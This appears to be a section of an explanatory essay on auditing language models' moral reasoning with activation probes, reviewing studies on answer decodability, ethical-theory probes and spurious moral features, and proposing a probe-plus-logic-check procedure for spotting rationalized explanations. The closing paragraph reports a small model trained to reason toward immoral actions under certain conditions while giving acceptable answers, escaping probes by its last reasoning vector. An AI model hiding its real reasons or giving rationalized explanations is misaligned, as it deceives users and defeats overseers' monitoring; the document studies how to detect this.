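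How early a probe can identify a model's answer also depends on the question's difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On questions that mostly test recall, probes could identify the final answer long before a monitor reading the text could. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's probe and the monitor improved at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote. Simple social judgments look more like the recall questions. Hard moral dilemmas may not, but none of these experiments included them.

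### Which ethical theory is the model using?

A probe can also look for the kind of reason a model is using. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason about 1,200 moral scenarios in four steps. For each step, GPT-OSS-120B divided 100 points among five theories: Kantian deontology, act utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories based on agreement. The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time. Its lead was often narrow, and its median score was 35 points.

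The researchers trained probes on two large open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict this division from the activations at the end of each step. They measured the error with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The best probe scored 0.123 for Llama and 0.137 for Qwen, while a baseline using only the step number scored 0.159 and 0.165. The probes identified the leading theory in 43% of first steps, and in 63% of last steps for Llama and 67% for Qwen.

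The internal signal therefore agreed moderately with the text, but this agreement isn't evidence that the text is causally faithful. The labels came from the written steps, and the researchers recorded the activations after the model wrote each one. A probe that detected words such as "duty" or "consequences" in the latest step would score well regardless of what caused the verdict. For an independent test, researchers could train the probe on other texts and apply it before the model starts to write. If the probe then detected reasoning about outcomes but the text appealed only to duty, the mismatch would be worth investigating.

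The steering results were inconclusive. Huang and colleagues compared the accuracy of responses that kept to one theory and responses that switched theories. Steering widened the gap from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen but changed it from 1.3 to −0.2 in Llama. The steered models also ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, which could explain some of the difference.

### What a probe may be detecting

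A probe can succeed by using anything that correlates with its labels. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, show how easily this could happen with moral judgments. In 14 open models, they located components that change the answer to prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The same components mattered about as much for judgments of prudence, manners, taste and evidence. Many internal features that had seemed moral responded mostly to the word "morally". A probe for moral disapproval might therefore also respond to descriptions of rudeness or ugliness.

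The models did represent the difference between moral and other standards. Removing the direction associated with moral words weakened moral judgments by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested this way. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) also found distinct directions in small models for six kinds of moral concern, such as care and fairness. The six directions overlapped, and the paper does not establish whether the shared part is moral or just reflects emotionally charged text.

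An auditor can also mistake what the model is about to say for its decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained to find the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, barely above chance. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to detect than the candidate about to be named, and Han and colleagues couldn't establish why. An auditor who finds "tell" in the activations halfway through the reasoning about Ana may have found only that the model is about to discuss telling her.

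Probes also require access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use them on closed models. Huang and colleagues could study GPT-5 only through its text. Probes need labelled cases too, so someone has to suspect a particular influence in advance. Most of the experiments on rationalization used questions with factual answers, and no one knows whether a probe trained on experts' hints would detect a user's reluctance to have a conversation.

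### Combining a probe with a logic check

None of these studies ran a solver on the reasoning they probed. For moral advice, an auditor could combine the two methods as follows:

1. Choose an influence to test, such as a remark that the user is dreading the conversation.
2. Run many dilemmas repeatedly with and without the remark, label the cases where it changed the usual verdict, and train a probe on the activations from before the reasoning.
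3. On new dilemmas that include the remark, record the activations and save the reasoning exactly as the model wrote it.
4. Translate the reasoning and check its logic without adding premises. The translator shouldn't know the probe's result, which could affect how they read an ambiguous sentence.

If the reasoning explicitly includes the user's dread as a reason, a signal from the probe is not evidence of rationalization. If the reasoning omits the dread, there are four possible combinations.

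| | Argument passes the logic check | Argument fails the logic check |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe signals the influence** | Valid argument that probably omits part of the cause | Faulty argument that probably also omits part of the cause |
| **Probe gives no signal** | Valid argument with no sign of this influence | Faulty argument with no sign of this influence |

The probe adds the most information in the top left cell. The argument from Ana's distress belongs there if the user's dread of the conversation determined the model's verdict. The auditor can test this by removing the remark about dread and asking the model again several times. If the dread did determine the verdict, the user can still judge the argument on its merits, but shouldn't expect the model to apply the same rule for someone who isn't dreading the conversation.

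In the top right cell, the two faults may be unrelated. The model may have left out a premise because most readers would supply it, while the remark influenced the verdict in some other way. But if the argument works only with the premise that the user's comfort justifies silence, the remark may explain both the verdict and the missing premise.

Many ordinary explanations will probably fall in the bottom right cell, since even good ones often fail a strict check. The auditor should first look for a translation error, then ask the model for the missing premise and test it on another case. The bottom left cell is the best result, but the premises may still be false, and other factors may have influenced the verdict.

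Because the probe makes errors, any single result is limited evidence. Suppose it flags 70% of the verdicts that the remark changed and 30% of the others, which is roughly the accuracy Mirtaheri and Belkin report for early detection. If the remark changed one verdict in ten, only about 21% of the flagged verdicts would be ones it changed. A flag is therefore a reason to rerun the case, but it doesn't establish that the model rationalized.

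Some experimental models do their intermediate reasoning in continuous vectors, which they feed back into themselves without turning them into words, so there is no reasoning text to formalise. In a small demonstration, *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) trained a small model of this kind to reason towards immoral actions under certain conditions while still giving acceptable answers. Probes could usually detect the immoral reasoning in the first vector, but did little better than chance by the last. An auditor could ask such a model to explain its answer in words and check that explanation, but the model would be writing it after it had decided.
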